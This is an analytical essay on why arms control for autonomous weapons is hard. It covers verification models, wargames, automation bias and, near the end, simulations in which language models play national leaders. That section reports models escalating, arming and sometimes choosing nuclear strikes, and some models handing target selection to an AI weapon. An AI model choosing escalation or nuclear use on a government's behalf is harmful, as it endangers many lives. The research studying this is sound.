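A government may reject a deal that would benefit both sides because its rival would benefit more. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes a trade-off Schelling identified between the gains two sides would share and each side's wish for the best possible position. A state that is behind also worries that a freeze would lock in its inferiority. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, observe that China seems unwilling to consider arms control until it catches up with the United States. But fear of relative loss is a reason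 to refuse particular terms, which negotiators can change. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, add that even a government set on nuclear superiority should want it at the lowest cost, so the wish for superiority cannot by itself rule out a deal.

A government also cannot bind its successors. Jervis points out that leaders change their minds, new ones take power, and new opportunities arise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which discusses how the United States could reassure rivals if it gained very powerful AI, divides the problem in two. A country's intentions may change, and its power may also change, so that a penalty large enough to deter it today would no longer do so once it is much stronger. Software makes the second part worse, because an update can reach a whole fleet of weapons at once.

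Monitoring can replace much of the trust that an arms control agreement would otherwise require, and political change can help negotiations. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that upheaval inside a rival state makes them more likely. A government that is 90% sure its rival would cheat does not negotiate. If a change of leadership lowers that to 50%, a closely monitored deal becomes worth the risk. In September 1987 President Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Three months later the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their intermediate-range land-based missiles. This path to agreement is less promising for autonomous weapons because they are difficult to monitor closely.

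Another common reason for refusing limits is dual use, meaning that a technology has both civilian and military uses. Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies that states have turned into weapons and show that they vary greatly in how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, and in how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Monitoring has to be closer if the two versions look alike, and if the technology is widely used, monitors will also learn much beyond the weapons they are checking.

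| | Few uses | Uses everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Military version easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: few obstacles to limits | Warships, artillery: limits that rely on spying or narrow inspections |
| Military version hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: limits with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since the 1970s: almost no limits |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner a "dead zone". The talks on banning anti-satellite weapons show how negotiations fail there. In 1978 and 1979 Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American space shuttle in a ban, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it. The Americans refused, but could not find a way to prove the shuttle was harmless. The Reagan administration told Congress in a 1984 report that the disclosures needed to verify a ban could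 create an unacceptable risk.

Dual use does not always prevent arms control. Every modern arms control agreement limits something with at least some civilian use, and technologies can move from one category to another. In 1964, when Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles shared boosters and launch sites, the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in silos and looked nothing like space rockets, and the two countries reached a deal. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to stay in the dead zone, but they are extrapolating, since they left out technologies that only improve other weapons. They suggest that states limit what armed forces do with AI instead of what they own. Other states can observe an attack, but too late to prevent the damage.

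States are also less willing to accept limits if they believe the leader will gain a lasting edge. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that military AI will be a race and "therefore speed wins". They reply that knowledge about AI leaks. In September 2024 the American company OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and revealed little about how it worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with the same ability. Arbel and Tokson think competitors learned where to put their effort simply by seeing the idea succeed.

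They concede that some leads last. A few countries have kept an advantage in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chipmaking for decades, because these depend on factories and on skills that nobody has written down. Autonomous weapons combine short-lived and lasting advantages. A rival may soon copy the software that recognises a tank, but the ability to build a million drones a year is much harder to copy. AI that speeds up AI research could also widen a lead faster than rivals can close it. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this, but a government that thinks they may be wrong has a motive to refuse limits. It also has a motive for caution, because, as Patell and Guest warn, a rival who believed the lead would be decisive might attack before the government gained it.

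### Why inspection can make a deal impossible

The remaining reason states resist limits is that inspectors can learn more than whether a state is complying. Coe and Vaynman built a general theory on this point, starting from the puzzle that two states that arm against each other often end up in a position they could have reached by agreement, but poorer. Fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain this, because a state that wants to prove it is not cheating could let its rival inspect.

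Their model has one state that may arm and another that watches it. In each period the watching state either offers a settlement of whatever the two are disputing or takes a costly step, such as attacking or building up its own forces. The other state decides whether to admit monitors, whether to accept the offer and whether to arm in secret. Secret arming costs it k and succeeds with probability s. If the attempt succeeds, everyone finds out. If it has not yet succeeded, the watching state detects it with probability p. A deal deters cheating when

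d × [s + p(1 − s)] × V ≥ d × s × G − k.

Here d is again the weight of the next period, and V is what the two states gain together from a deal rather than the conflict or arming that would follow its collapse. G is how much better off the cheating state would be if it succeeded than if the deal collapsed. The left side is the most the cheating state can expect to lose through discovery, and the right side is what it can expect to gain from one period of secret arming. The inequality sets a minimum for p, and Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It is higher when a state can arm quickly or when the new weapons would matter a lot.

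If spies and satellites can reach that minimum, the two states can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise the arming state has to allow inspections, but the watching state must not learn so much from monitoring that it would rather attack, or build forces to exploit the weaknesses it has found, than keep the deal. This security requirement sets a maximum for p. If the minimum is above the maximum, no deal is possible.

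In the model, if inspection revealed nothing except whether a state was arming, a deal would always exist, even if cheating would be quick and decisive. With perfect monitoring, cheating would play out exactly as arming would have without a deal, so the deal could not leave the watching state worse off. Both states would also save the cost of arming while the deal held.

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three sets of negotiations. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s although it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. To confirm this, inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that hid the programmes, but that office also protected his life, and the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as a sign of guilt. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspection of armies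 and air forces partly because it would reveal what a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard", while the naval powers limited battleships because spies could easily count them. During the Cold War, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised it could not accept such inspections itself. The INF Treaty became possible after negotiators settled for narrower access, with a sensor at a factory gate that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of others.

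These rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but because the authors chose the cases, the sample cannot show how often the trade-off prevents a deal. A government can also use secrecy as an excuse. In the 1980s the Soviet leadership concluded that its military resisted inspectors mainly to hide waste and incompetence. When a government says inspection would be too dangerous, its rivals have little way of knowing whether it is right.

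### A weapon that changes with its settings

Autonomy increases the access inspectors need to verify a limit and reduces the access a state can safely allow. Suppose inspectors visit an airbase to confirm that its drones need a person's approval for each attack. As Altmann and Sauer point out, the weapons can look the same either way, and a state that wanted to cheat could change the software back within minutes. The inspectors would have to read the software, confirm that the drones were running the version they had read, and make sure nobody changed it later.

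An enemy with access to the software could also learn how the drone recognises a tank, and so how to build a decoy that fools it. Vaynman and Volpe expect states to refuse such access, because they will use the same methods in their other weapons and their commercial products. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting". Missiles pose fewer problems because they are large and come out of factories that satellites can find, and inspectors can count them without learning how they find their targets.

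Suppose, as a simplified example, that cheating on a ban gains a state 10 if undetected and loses it 20 if detected. If p is the probability of detection, the expected gain from cheating is 10(1 − p) − 20p, or 10 − 30p, which is negative once p is above 1/3. Suppose also that the ban is worth 6 to each state, and that inspection exposes secrets worth 24p to the inspected state. The state will accept inspection only if 24p is less than 6, so p has to be below 1/4. No value of p meets both conditions, so the two states cannot make a deal, although both would like the ban.

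For missiles, suppose inspection lowers each state's payoff by only 6p, because there are fewer secrets to reveal. A 1/3 chance of detection then lowers the payoff by 2, which leaves each state better off by 4. The value of the ban and the temptation to cheat are the same in both cases, and only the amount an inspector learns by accident differs.

The next table shows how much each number would have to change, with the others held fixed, before the states could agree to ban autonomous weapons.

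| | In the example | A deal becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from undetected cheating | 10 | below 6.7 |
| Loss if caught | 20 | above 30 |
| Value of the ban to each state | 6 | above 8 |
| Cost of inspection, as a multiple of p | 24 | below 18 |
| Detection odds without any inspection | 0 | above 1/12 |

### Logs, inquiries and visible restraint

Specialists who favour a treaty have proposed ways to verify human control without access to the software, such as a tamper-resistant log. Each time an operator orders an attack, the weapon system records the command, the time, the operator's identity and what the operator could see. It computes a short code from the record and sends only the code to an international body. The code reveals nothing about the attack, but if anyone altered the record later, the code would no longer match it.

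Logs mainly reduce the cost of inspection. If they cut it from 24p to 12p, where p is the chance of detection, a 1/3 chance would cost 4, and a ban worth 6 would be worth having. But a log records only past attacks, and only by weapons that keep one. A drone that has never fired has an empty log, and a state could keep a second, unlogged mode ready for war. War could also strengthen the incentive to cheat. If the gain from cheating rose to 30 and the loss from being caught fell to 10, since a country fighting for survival has less to fear from exposure, the chance of detection would have to exceed 3/4. At 12p, that would cost more than 9, while the ban is worth only 6, so logs that could sustain a ban in peacetime would not be enough in war.

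Challenge inquiries would let one state demand the records of a particular incident, such as an attack in which dozens of drones chose targets within a second. The accused state would expose one engagement instead of its whole arsenal. Inquiries could also raise the penalty for being caught, because a proven violation is harder to deny than a suspicion. In the example, that penalty would have to rise from 20 to 30, and embarrassment alone probably would not raise it that much.

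A state might also demand inquiries just to collect secrets, and an innocent state might refuse one and look guilty, as Iraq did. Coe and Vaynman suggest having a third party conduct the inquiries and report only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to trust the third party, but the United States reportedly used the United Nations inspections in Iraq for spying. Their model also assumes that monitoring never accuses an innocent state. They say a few false alarms would make little difference, but many would make a deal harder, because a state that expects punishment anyway has less reason to comply.

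A state can show restraint without waiting for an agreement. It could base its drones too far from a border for a surprise attack, or build drones that cannot fly for long without a ground crew. Rivals could see this by satellite. If satellites alone gave them a 0.2 chance of detecting a violation, inspections would need to add only about 0.13, at a cost of 3.2, to make the ban worthwhile. Basing drones far back also reduces what their owner could gain by cheating. A promise to keep a human in the loop is less useful, because nobody can see whether it is being kept. Patell and Guest note that a public promise can still constrain a government, because breaking it would damage the government's reputation, but they doubt that this damage would outweigh a very large military gain.

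In the example, a deal becomes possible if the cost of inspection falls from 24p to 20p and the loss from being caught rises from 20 to 25, but neither change is enough alone. With both changes, the necessary probability of detection falls to 0.29, which costs 5.7. So a combination of measures might verify a ban on autonomous weapons even if no single measure can. Nobody has measured the real values, though, and governments have little reason to reveal them.

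### Arms race or ordinary modernisation

It is not clear that states are racing. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre argues that they are not. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more comparable states, caused by their rivalry. Military budgets normally grow by 4% or 5% a year after inflation, but by more than 10% in an arms race. One estimate put American military spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget. Scharre adds that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and that a state modernising its forces is not racing just because it has a rival in mind.

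The spending test may miss the relevant competition, because software is cheap next to ships and missiles. A 25% rise in that $5 billion in one year would have raised the American defence budget by less than 0.2%. The estimate is also from 2020, so it is weak evidence about 2026. Scharre himself thinks that states could be in an "arms race in speed", like the one biologists describe between predators and prey, in which both evolve to run faster and neither gains on the other. He fears that states will hand over more and more decisions to machines to keep up, until wars become harder to control and to end.

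Writers in 2026 still disagree about whether AI competition is an arms race. Arbel and Tokson go further than Scharre, arguing that a contest with no finish line is not a race, and that calling it one makes each side see the other's investment as a threat. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* argues that there are so many possible measures, and so little agreement on which matter, that a selective writer can make either side look like the leader. By contrast, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, say that arms-race dynamics are already observable, and expect regional wars to speed them up by showing what AI weapons can do.

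Much of this dispute is about a word, but a state's reason for automating has practical consequences. If it automates because its rival does, the rival's restraint might persuade it to stop. If it automates because missiles are fast, soldiers are expensive or a contractor has a good product, the rival's restraint will change little. Wallace's definition of an arms race includes only growth that comes from the rivalry, not from pressures at home. Total spending does not show which motive is at work, and few governments would admit to using a rival as an excuse. Both motives may be present, and arms-race stability depends on the balance between them.

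### Whether racing cuts safety testing

Scharre also worries about a race to put weapons into service before engineers have finished testing them. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. The programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, and in April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme's manager blamed a rush to meet a funding deadline. The pressure came from a budget rather than a foreign competitor, so the case is imperfect evidence about racing, but it does show that an armed force will skip tests when it is in a hurry.

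*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the effect of rivalry among several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

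In the case of two teams that know each other's skill, the leader is ahead by a gap g and chooses a safety level s, which is the probability of avoiding disaster if it wins. The team behind can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under s − g, which makes its victory worth about s − g. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s, where e is the level of enmity between the teams. It stays behind only if (1 − e)s is at least s − g, so the leader's safety level can be at most g/e. With a gap of 0.2 and total enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If e is 0.5, the chance falls to 60%. If e is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

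Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that more enmity makes disaster more likely, and that more teams can too. They also report, as a surprising result, that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. In Coe and Vaynman's model, by contrast, transparency allows states to stop arming. The two results are compatible because they concern different information. Restraint is safer for a state that knows its rival is keeping an agreement, but a state that learns its rival is just behind has more to lose by being cautious. An inspector who counts a rival's autonomous weapons may reveal both.

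The model's assumptions only partly fit autonomous weapons. It has a single prize and winner, whereas armies keep buying drones and can copy what works. In the model, a disaster harms everyone equally, but an autonomous weapon that fails is likely to kill its owner's troops first, or to miss the enemy, which gives armed forces a selfish reason to test it. Safety work may also be worth a delay, since a reliable weapon may win more battles than one that arrives six months earlier. However, armed forces tolerate accidents more than most organisations do. Scharre reports that accidents caused nearly 32% of American military deaths between 2006 and 2020.

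The assumption that carries over best is that a team does not suffer all the harm its carelessness causes. If a faulty swarm set off a war, both countries would suffer, so the swarm's owner has less reason to test for such faults than the two countries have together.

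## Wargames and experiments with people

Theory does not settle how governments react when machines act or are lost, or whether people will check the machines' output. No two major powers have fought each other with autonomous forces, so researchers study these questions with wargames and experiments.

### How a wargame produces evidence

In a wargame, players take the part of a government or a military staff, read a scenario and choose their moves. The organisers record the decisions, and note-takers can also record the arguments behind them, which a survey would miss. The opponent may be another team or a script. *Wargames as Data* (2023) describes the trade-off, using a game in which teams act as a national cabinet and spend three hours on a crisis between fictional countries. A scripted opponent makes the same moves against every team, so researchers can compare how the teams respond.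 But the players' moves then have little effect on what happens next, unlike in a real crisis, where the other side reacts.

Designers also decide what the machines can do. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) added autonomous combat vehicles to a commercial tabletop game by changing its rules and combat statistics. Players can show how they would use such vehicles, but the designers determine how reliable the vehicles are.

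A single wargame is weak evidence about whether machine control of weapons makes war more likely. Suppose a crisis turns into war in 30% of games when people control the weapons and in 50% when machines do. If one game with machines ends in war, it might well have ended that way with people in control. Researchers would need about 90 games of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Few can gather that many experts, so most run a scenario a handful of times and rely heavily on what the players said.

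### RAND's war over the Senkaku Islands

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame in which China faced the United States and its allies, and both sides had large autonomous forces. According to RAND's summary, the speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation, and players changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve. The moves centred on the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, as Junichi Fukuda recounts in a 2020 article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan.

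| Move | Result |
|---|---|
| The United States uses a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision system | Little effect, because the carrier is not very modern |
| The United States and Japan hold exercises near the islands with their ships' missile defences on full autonomy | China watches |
| China, following its AI's advice, blockades one Japanese port with one destroyer | The Americans see no point in it, and the blockade fails |
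| China uses submarines, drones and AI to keep Japanese civilian ships in port | An uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sinks |
| The United States and Japan send forces to hunt the submarines | China shoots down their uncrewed aircraft |
| The United States and Japan sink a crewed Chinese submarine | The first deaths |
| China fires missiles at the American and Japanese fleets | Casualties; the fleets withdraw and China declares victory |

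The American players said that if the game had gone on, they would have considered attacking China's carriers.

In this account, most of the escalation came from misunderstanding. The Americans could not work out what the one-ship blockade was for. China may have seen the cargo ship and the aircraft as low-risk targets because nobody was aboard, but its opponents replied by killing a submarine crew. Each side acted deliberately and misjudged the response, which is inadvertent escalation. No step in Fukuda's account looks like a flash war. The moves give more support to the idea that machine decisions can confuse a rival than to the idea that machine speed causes escalation, even though RAND names speed as a cause.

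Autonomy settings may also work badly as signals in a real crisis because rivals could not readily verify them, as CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) notes.

RAND explained the outcome by who made the decisions and who was in danger. It judged escalation least likely when people decide and machines do most of the fighting, which was roughly how the United States and Japan operated, and most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire, as on the Chinese side. But the American and Japanese approach had the drawback of leaving China to choose when to escalate.

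One game cannot confirm this explanation. China differed from its opponents in relying on AI for decisions and in having more people exposed, and it opened the game by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. To find out which difference mattered, RAND would have had to replay the crisis many times, changing one of them at a time.

### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The incidents differed in other ways too, so comparing them cannot establish whether the crew made the difference. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) tested the effect of having a crew by holding everything else constant.

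Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ran the games in autumn 2017 at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and at Harvard, according to his article in the online magazine War on the Rocks. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, each acting as an American planning staff. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia fires a missile at an American reconnaissance aircraft flying over an American ally, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three read that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

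| | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crew lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Proposed a military recovery operation | 1, "if easy" | 2 |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

If three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes whatever they lost, chance would have put all three in the crewed group only once in 35 times. The result is therefore unlikely to be luck, but seven teams are far too few to measure the size of the effect, and Lin-Greenberg makes no statistical claim from them.

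The players' discussions help to explain the result. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." They still worried, more than Lin-Greenberg had expected, that doing nothing would invite attacks on crewed aircraft. They proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later drones and shows of force. Teams that had lost a crew talked about resolve and bringing the bodies home, but they too tried to limit the damage. One team argued over whether to hold fire or destroy a company of missile launchers, then settled on striking a single launch site from outside Katunian airspace.

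Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers about a similar scenario, asking them to choose among five responses, from no action to a limited airstrike. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued or captured, so deaths do not explain the whole difference.

His experiments concern remotely piloted aircraft and measure the reaction to losing a machine. They do not show how a government would react if a rival's machine killed its people by mistake, the event central to the flash war argument.

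### Whether the drone experiments contradict RAND

An essay on The Forge, an Australian defence website, objects that Lin-Greenberg's result leaves out moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone or something else bears the consequences. Its best example is from February 2018, when Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, then bombed the base that had launched it. Syrian missiles brought down one of the Israeli jets, and Israel responded by striking Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. The essay argues that Iran would have been very unlikely to send a crewed aircraft into such well-defended airspace.

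The case supports both sides. Using a drone probably encouraged Iran to start the incident, but the wider Israeli strikes came after a crewed jet had gone down, as Lin-Greenberg would expect. He accepts the point about moral hazard, and in another of his wargames, players who expected no retaliation were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones. Vercesi (2026), in *The Remote Revolution*, reports a talk in which Lin-Greenberg, discussing his 2025 book of the same name, argued that drones make confrontations more frequent but each one less likely to spread.

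Whether drones make war more or less likely overall depends on the number of clashes multiplied by the chance that each one escalates. Suppose crewed patrols lead to two clashes a year, each with a 10% chance of growing into a larger conflict. That makes 0.2 larger conflicts a year. If drones lower the chance to 3% but raise the number of clashes to ten, the figure rises to 0.3, even though each clash is less likely to escalate. With only four clashes it would be 0.12. Lin-Greenberg's main experiment addresses the chance of escalation and takes the first clash as given. RAND's game let players on both sides start clashes as well as respond to them, but it produced a single sequence of events.

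The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. In RAND's game the United States and Japan sank the submarine after a blockade, the loss of a cargo ship and attacks on their aircraft, rather than going to war over one drone. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated attacks on drones to bring harsher responses.

They also agree about signalling. RAND found that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. In Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019), Lin-Greenberg says that some players given a choice between a B-2 bomber and an uncrewed equivalent sent the crewed aircraft because it showed "skin in the game", though many wanted to send both. A government is less likely to fight over an aircraft with nobody in it, which makes losing the aircraft less dangerous but also makes it a weaker threat.

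### A rival whose algorithms nobody understands

In early 2023, CSIS tested whether it matters how much a government knows about its rival's AI. The 29 players, all with at least ten years of experience in national security, advised a nuclear-armed state called Green. Green's rival, Purple, also had nuclear weapons and was in a maritime dispute with Green's ally. A script made Purple escalate in every round, first to limited strikes on the ally and then to wide conventional attacks that also hit Green's early-warning radars. The organisers randomly split the players into two groups. One knew how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and decision-making, and the other knew only that Purple had such AI.

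In the opening round, CSIS found no statistically significant difference in how forcefully the groups responded. More than 60% of players in each group combined several tools, such as diplomacy and economic pressure. Both groups also sent more surveillance to the region, although some players worried that Purple's automated warning systems might mistake it for preparation for an attack. The groups differed sharply in the last round. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes and tried to leave Purple a way out. Those who did not know chose heavier conventional strikes, reasoning that a hard blow might end the fighting sooner.

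CSIS reads the first result as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, which goes further than the experiment allows. Purple had AI in both groups, so the game tested only the effect of knowing about that AI. The groups were also small, with about 15 people in each. An experiment of that size will usually detect an influence that raises the share of players making a choice from 25% to 75%, but it will usually miss one that raises it from 30% to 50%. The players in each group also discussed the crisis together, so their choices were not fully independent.

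The last round suggests, though from the same small numbers, that a government may escalate by hitting harder because it cannot tell how its rival's machines will respond. States could reduce that danger by telling each other more about their systems, but as Coe and Vaynman's model shows, a state may fear that what it reveals will help its rival attack.

### Safety rules that one side could adopt alone

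CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, ran an exercise on uncrewed vehicles in the South China Sea. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes the scenario, set six years in the future, in which an American carrier group goes to support the Philippines against Chinese incursions. Both superpowers have large numbers of aerial drones, uncrewed ships and small uncrewed submarines. The experts tested several confidence-building measures, ranging from a unilateral American statement to an extensive agreement with China. They concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for these vehicles even if China refused to, or agreed and then broke them.

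Tom Shugart, the retired submarine commander who convened the exercise, argued that the United States would give up little because it would probably program its vehicles to behave that way anyway. He also argued that a public standard would put pressure on China to moderate its behaviour, and that if Chinese vehicles acted unpredictably, the American ones would at least not add to the confusion.

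If Shugart is right, safety rules differ from the restraint in the previous section's model, where a state that holds back alone gets the worst result. A navy loses almost nothing by keeping its uncrewed ships from cutting across other ships' paths, so it can follow such a rule without trusting its rival. This would not be true of a rule against firing first, because a navy that followed it alone could lose its fleet. CNAS argues that in missile warfare at sea a smaller navy that lands a surprise salvo may become the larger one within minutes.

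This conclusion rests on the judgement of experts who had played through one scenario. Their exercise did not measure how often crises escalate with and without the rules. According to a CNAS summary of the exercise, the rules may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis, when uncrewed systems could themselves add stability. Governments might then drop the rules to use the machines as a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation, a way to act forcefully without risking lives. CNAS also concedes that few major wars have begun with an accidental clash between ships or aircraft.

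### Keeping a person in the loop

In autumn 2025, Vox journalist Joshua Keating took part in a Hoover Institution game, which he described in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026). He and a group of congressional and policy specialists in Washington played the generals who advise the Chinese president during a confrontation over Taiwan. A naval commander asked permission to switch on an AI hub that could coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the region and return fire faster than any person. The hub had been 95% accurate in tests but had never been used in combat. If 200 ships and aircraft were in the area, that accuracy could mean misjudging about ten.

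Keating's group switched the hub on but required a person to give the final order to fire. Every other group also kept a person in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. The system malfunctioned anyway and killed Americans, but the organisers had scripted this, so it is not evidence of how often such systems would fail. The main finding is the players' caution, which supports Michael Horowitz's view that armed forces want to keep control.

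*Human vs. Machine* (2024) describes a similar game about an AI-enabled weapon, in which the researchers randomly varied what they told teams about the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training. This let them test whether a more accurate weapon or a better-trained crew changes the orders that advisers recommend to the president. The researchers also ran the game with AI models, whose choices are best discussed with the other AI simulations.

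A person in the loop helps only if that person questions what the machine reports. According to The Forge essay, automation turns operators into monitors, and people who only watch are bad at spotting rare faults. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Volunteers monitored instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. The other instruments were always right, so volunteers could catch the aid's mistakes by checking them. Those with the aid missed problems it failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice even when the instruments and their training contradicted it. Volunteers without the aid did better at monitoring.

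In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn examined who is most likely to make this mistake. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to defer to it too readily, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. This pattern resembles the path from overtrust to calibrated trust that Horowitz later proposed for armed forces, except that it begins with distrust. But the experiment compared different people at one moment, so it cannot show that any individual, let alone an army, follows this pattern as experience grows.

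These results make the Hoover game's finding less reassuring. Its players insisted on a human decision, but the game did not test whether the officer giving the final order would notice that the hub had picked the wrong target. An officer with a few seconds and a screen showing a hostile missile has less opportunity to check than Skitka's volunteers had.

### Stakes, secrecy and time

Lin-Greenberg warns that low stakes and a compressed timetable may make wargame players more willing to take risks than they would be in a real crisis. His own design partly guards against this bias because it compares responses to losing a drone with responses to losing a crew. If all seven teams were equally too bold, the difference between those responses could still be real, although actual governments might respond more mildly to both losses. RAND's game has no comparison group, so the same bias would directly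 affect its main finding that the crisis escalated.

Secrecy limits what players can contribute. Lin-Greenberg invented his countries so that officers could take part without revealing classified information, and the Hoover organisers gave players a single figure for the hub's accuracy. A real commander might have to decide whether to believe a contractor's optimistic tests or a rumour of failures, and would know even less about the enemy's software.

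The players' nationality is a related problem. In Keating's group, the players advising China's president were Americans. Both CSIS and Lin-Greenberg say that future games should include players from other countries, because Chinese or Russian officers may interpret the loss of a drone differently.

Time is the hardest thing for a wargame to reproduce. Lin-Greenberg's teams had half an hour for one decision, and no human player can act out a fight that lasts two seconds, so the organisers have to announce how it ended. Players can realistically decide beforehand how much authority the machines will have, since real commanders would also make that choice before the shooting. Players in different games chose differently. The American and Japanese players in RAND's game let their ships' missile defences fire by themselves during an exercise, while every group in the Hoover game refused to let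 its system fire without an order. The RAND players were making a show of resolve with a familiar type of defensive weapon, whereas the Hoover players were deciding whether to trust an untried system with a whole fleet. Any of these differences might explain the result, and a game that varied them separately could test which one does.

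## Simulations in which AI models make the decisions

Language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to write and answer questions, can play a wargame cheaply and as often as researchers like. *Human vs. Machine*, for example, simulated 80 games for each version of its set-up. The paper predicts that governments will also use models this way, because a staff could try out far more crises than people have time to play. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that the US Department of Defense was testing five language models for military planning in 2023. A model may therefore advise a government in a crisis even if it isn't allowed to command anything.

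### The first simulations

Rivera and colleagues invented eight countries, named them after colours and had one model play all of them. Each country had a short history and goals loosely based on those of a real power, and some of the goals conflicted. On each of 14 simulated days, a country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27 that ran from trade talks to a nuclear strike. A separate model then described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, ten times each, in three situations: after an invasion, after a cyberattack, and with no earlier incident.

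They scored every action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. The table shows the games that began without an incident.

| Model | Average escalation score | Nuclear strikes as a share of all actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 0.21% |
| Claude 2 | 4.8 | 0% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 4.4 | 0.20% |
| GPT-4 Base | 19.1 | 7.1% |

Llama 2 Chat had the lowest average score but still used nuclear weapons, so a low average does not rule out the rare choice that matters most. GPT-4 Base lacks the later training that teaches GPT-4 to follow instructions and avoid harm. That training seems to matter a great deal, although a model without it also gives less coherent answers.

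Military strength rose in every type of game with every model, even though countries could disarm and the rules rewarded disarming with more political stability. This looks like an arms race, but the researchers had told some countries to want a different world order, which is a reason to arm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* reports that Xu and colleagues found similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models.

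Rivera and colleagues had no human players to compare with the models. *Human vs. Machine* compared people with models in a simulated crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. First 214 specialists in 48 teams played the game, then three OpenAI models did. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as people did. The number was ten for GPT-4 and only nine for the newer GPT-4o. The models were more likely than people to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets.

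Telling the human teams that the weapon was more accurate or its crew better trained did not significantly change their orders, though 48 teams may be too few to detect a moderate effect. The game provided no evidence that advisers give a machine more authority when it is more reliable.

The models were poor at imitating particular people. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or an "aggressive sociopath" did not significantly change the models' choices, and the simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed with each other. A government therefore cannot learn from such a game how a crisis would change under a different president.

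### Three models in a nuclear crisis

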